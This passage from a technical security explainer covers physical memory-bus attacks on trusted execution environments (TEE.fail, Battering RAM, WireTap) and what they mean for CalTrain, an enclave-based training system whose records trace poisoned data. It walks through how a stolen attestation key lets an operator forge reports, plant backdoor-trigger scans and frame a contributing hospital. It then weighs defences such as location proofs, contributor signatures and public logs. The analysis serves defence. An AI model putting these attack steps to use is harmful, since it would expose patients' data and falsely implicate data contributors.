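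| Battering RAM | Physical access and a device costing about $50 | Power to read and change SGX memory, and to hide backdoors in AMD virtual machines | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | An Intel chip's certification key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Out of scope |

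"Out of scope" means that the manufacturers never promised to protect against this kind of physical attack. AMD plans no mitigation, according to its notice on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told the researchers that an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the certification key from an Intel machine that had all its security updates. They could then sign false reports that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted. Earlier work had put the price of the kind of equipment they used at about $170,000. According to the developer's article, the attack takes about 15 minutes, compared with under 45 for WireTap.

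The attack also defeated Nvidia's protection without breaking the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own and ran the work on unprotected hardware. The virtual machine is supposed to check which GPU it is using, but a fake virtual machine can skip that check. A confidential GPU's protection therefore depends on the security of the processor it is attached to.

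These attacks exploit a change in memory encryption that made it possible to train large models in enclaves. Server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a step back from earlier SGX chips for personal computers, which had stronger encryption but could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. The newer design protects up to a terabyte. CalTrain ran on one of the older chips, so moving it to current servers would raise its memory limit but weaken its encryption.

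Gu and colleagues assumed that the operator couldn't break into the processor package. The bus attacks leave the package intact, so the enclave's secrets can leak even when that assumption holds.

### When an attacker can read the enclave

An operator that can read the enclave's memory but can't forge an attestation report can still copy the scans, the model and the fingerprints. It can also copy the contributors' encryption keys and use them to decrypt every upload it has stored, including scans that were not in memory at the time, and no later update can make any of those scans secret again.

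The linkage record may remain usable in an investigation after this, even though the patients' privacy is gone. If the enclaves have already signed h_Ω and every hospital has a copy, reading memory doesn't let the operator change a name in the record.

An earlier leak puts the record at greater risk because the operator can then use hospital B's shared key to submit fake scans in the hospital's name. If the enclave signs records with its own software key, the operator can also copy that key and later sign a different record. The enclave can avoid this second problem by using the processor's report instead of a software key.

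An attacker who can change memory, as in Battering RAM, doesn't need any keys to falsify a record. The attacker could replace "hospital A" with "hospital B" while the enclave is building the record. The processor would then sign the false record with its real key, because the program's initial measurement is still correct.

### When an attacker has the attestation key

A stolen attestation key does more damage because the operator no longer needs an enclave. The operator can run an ordinary program and sign a report containing the measurement that the hospitals expect. The report passes the hospitals' checks, so they send their keys. WireTap demonstrated this on the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private. The attack used a forged report to join the network and obtain the secret from which the network derives its keys.

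The operator can now frame hospital B. It takes some of hospital B's tumour scans, adds a white square to each, labels them "clear", and encrypts them with hospital B's key. It trains the model on them and writes linkage records that name hospital B. Finally, it signs statements connecting the dataset, the model and the records.

CalTrain's checks would all support the accusation. The scans have valid authentication tags, their fingerprints lie close to the misclassified input, and the records match the signed root. Hospital B could give investigators only scans without squares, whose hashes don't match, so it would look as if it had destroyed the evidence.

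The stolen key can come from any trusted Intel chip, not just the one in the operator's server, because it can sign reports for programs on other machines. Contributors who accept every genuine chip therefore depend on the security of the least protected one. The theft could also happen after training, because a report has no reliable date. An operator that trained honestly could steal a key two years later and produce a new record for the same model.

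These attacks also make it easier for a guilty contributor to blame the operator, who would have trouble proving that nobody ever attached a $1,000 device to its server.

### Proving where the machine is

Physical attacks are much harder in a guarded data centre. Rezabek and colleagues therefore combine the processor's TDX report with a second report from the cloud company that owns the building. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software the machine loaded. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key. A match between the TPM's measurements and those in the TDX report is evidence that the virtual machine is running on the cloud company's hardware.

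Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google Cloud and proved, in a formal model, that an operator can't pass the check by combining reports from different machines. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the runtime registers needed for the comparison.

Cloud companies could make this simpler by signing a statement about each processor they own. According to the developer's article, Google doesn't do this for TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines, so anyone can download its firmware, run it at home on a TDX machine, and get a report that looks like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft certifies that a machine is in its cloud, but the processor's launch measurement covers Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's system. Intel has published a standard format for ownership statements, Platform Ownership Endorsement, but the article says the tools for it were not yet available.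 Another project, also called Proof of Cloud, relies on witnesses to confirm where machines are.

These checks help most when the operator rents its server. If a start-up trains the hospitals' model in Google's cloud, proof of location shows that the start-up's staff can't attach a device to the memory. If Google itself is the operator, the same proof shows that the machine is held by the party the hospitals didn't want to trust. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more from a damaged reputation than it could gain from an attack. That may be true, but contributors would still have to trust the operator with their data, which CalTrain was supposed to make unnecessary.

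Hospitals could also accept reports only from specific processors they know to be in a safe place, so that a key stolen from any other chip would be useless.

### Protecting the record without trusting the chip

Contributor signatures protect best against framing. Even with a stolen attestation key, the operator can't add the scans with white squares to the list that hospital B signed, because hospital B's private key never enters the enclave.

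The signature doesn't cover the fingerprints, because the enclave computes them after training. A dishonest operator could give one of hospital B's genuine scans a false fingerprint that lies close to the misclassified input. Before accusing anyone, investigators should check for this by running the original scan through the released model, which takes a single forward pass, and comparing the resulting fingerprint with the recorded one.

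An operator could also train on poisoned scans of its own and leave them out of the record. The search would then return harmless neighbours, and checking their fingerprints would reveal nothing wrong. To test for this, the hospitals could retrain the model from the signed data on a machine they trust. If the backdoor disappears, something outside the record probably caused it, although one retraining run wouldn't be conclusive because results can vary between runs.

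When the operator releases the model, it publishes h_M and h_Ω in a public log. Only hashes need to be public. Anyone can read the log, and old entries can't be changed, so someone who steals a key two years later can't replace the original record, and the operator can't show different records to different hospitals. The log doesn't verify that the original entry was true, so each hospital has to compare it with its own list before accepting the model.

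Running the same work on hardware from different manufacturers protects the record but puts the data at greater risk. Suppose two operators run the same work, one on Intel processors and one on AMD, and each machine has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. There is a 1% chance that both are compromised, which is the only way a false record passes. But the scans leak if either machine is compromised, and the chance of that is 19%. The developer's article makes the same general point, that extra operators strengthen integrity and weaken secrecy. The real chance of a false record would be higher than 1%, since TEE.fail worked on both manufacturers' processors. The two machines would also produce slightly different fingerprints because of rounding, so investigators would have to compare fingerprints approximately and everything else exactly.

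Cryptographic proofs of training would remove the need to trust any chip, but they are still far too slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a figure of about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG11, a fairly small image network. At that rate, proving the nearly 4,700 steps in CalTrain's 12-epoch run would take about 49 days.
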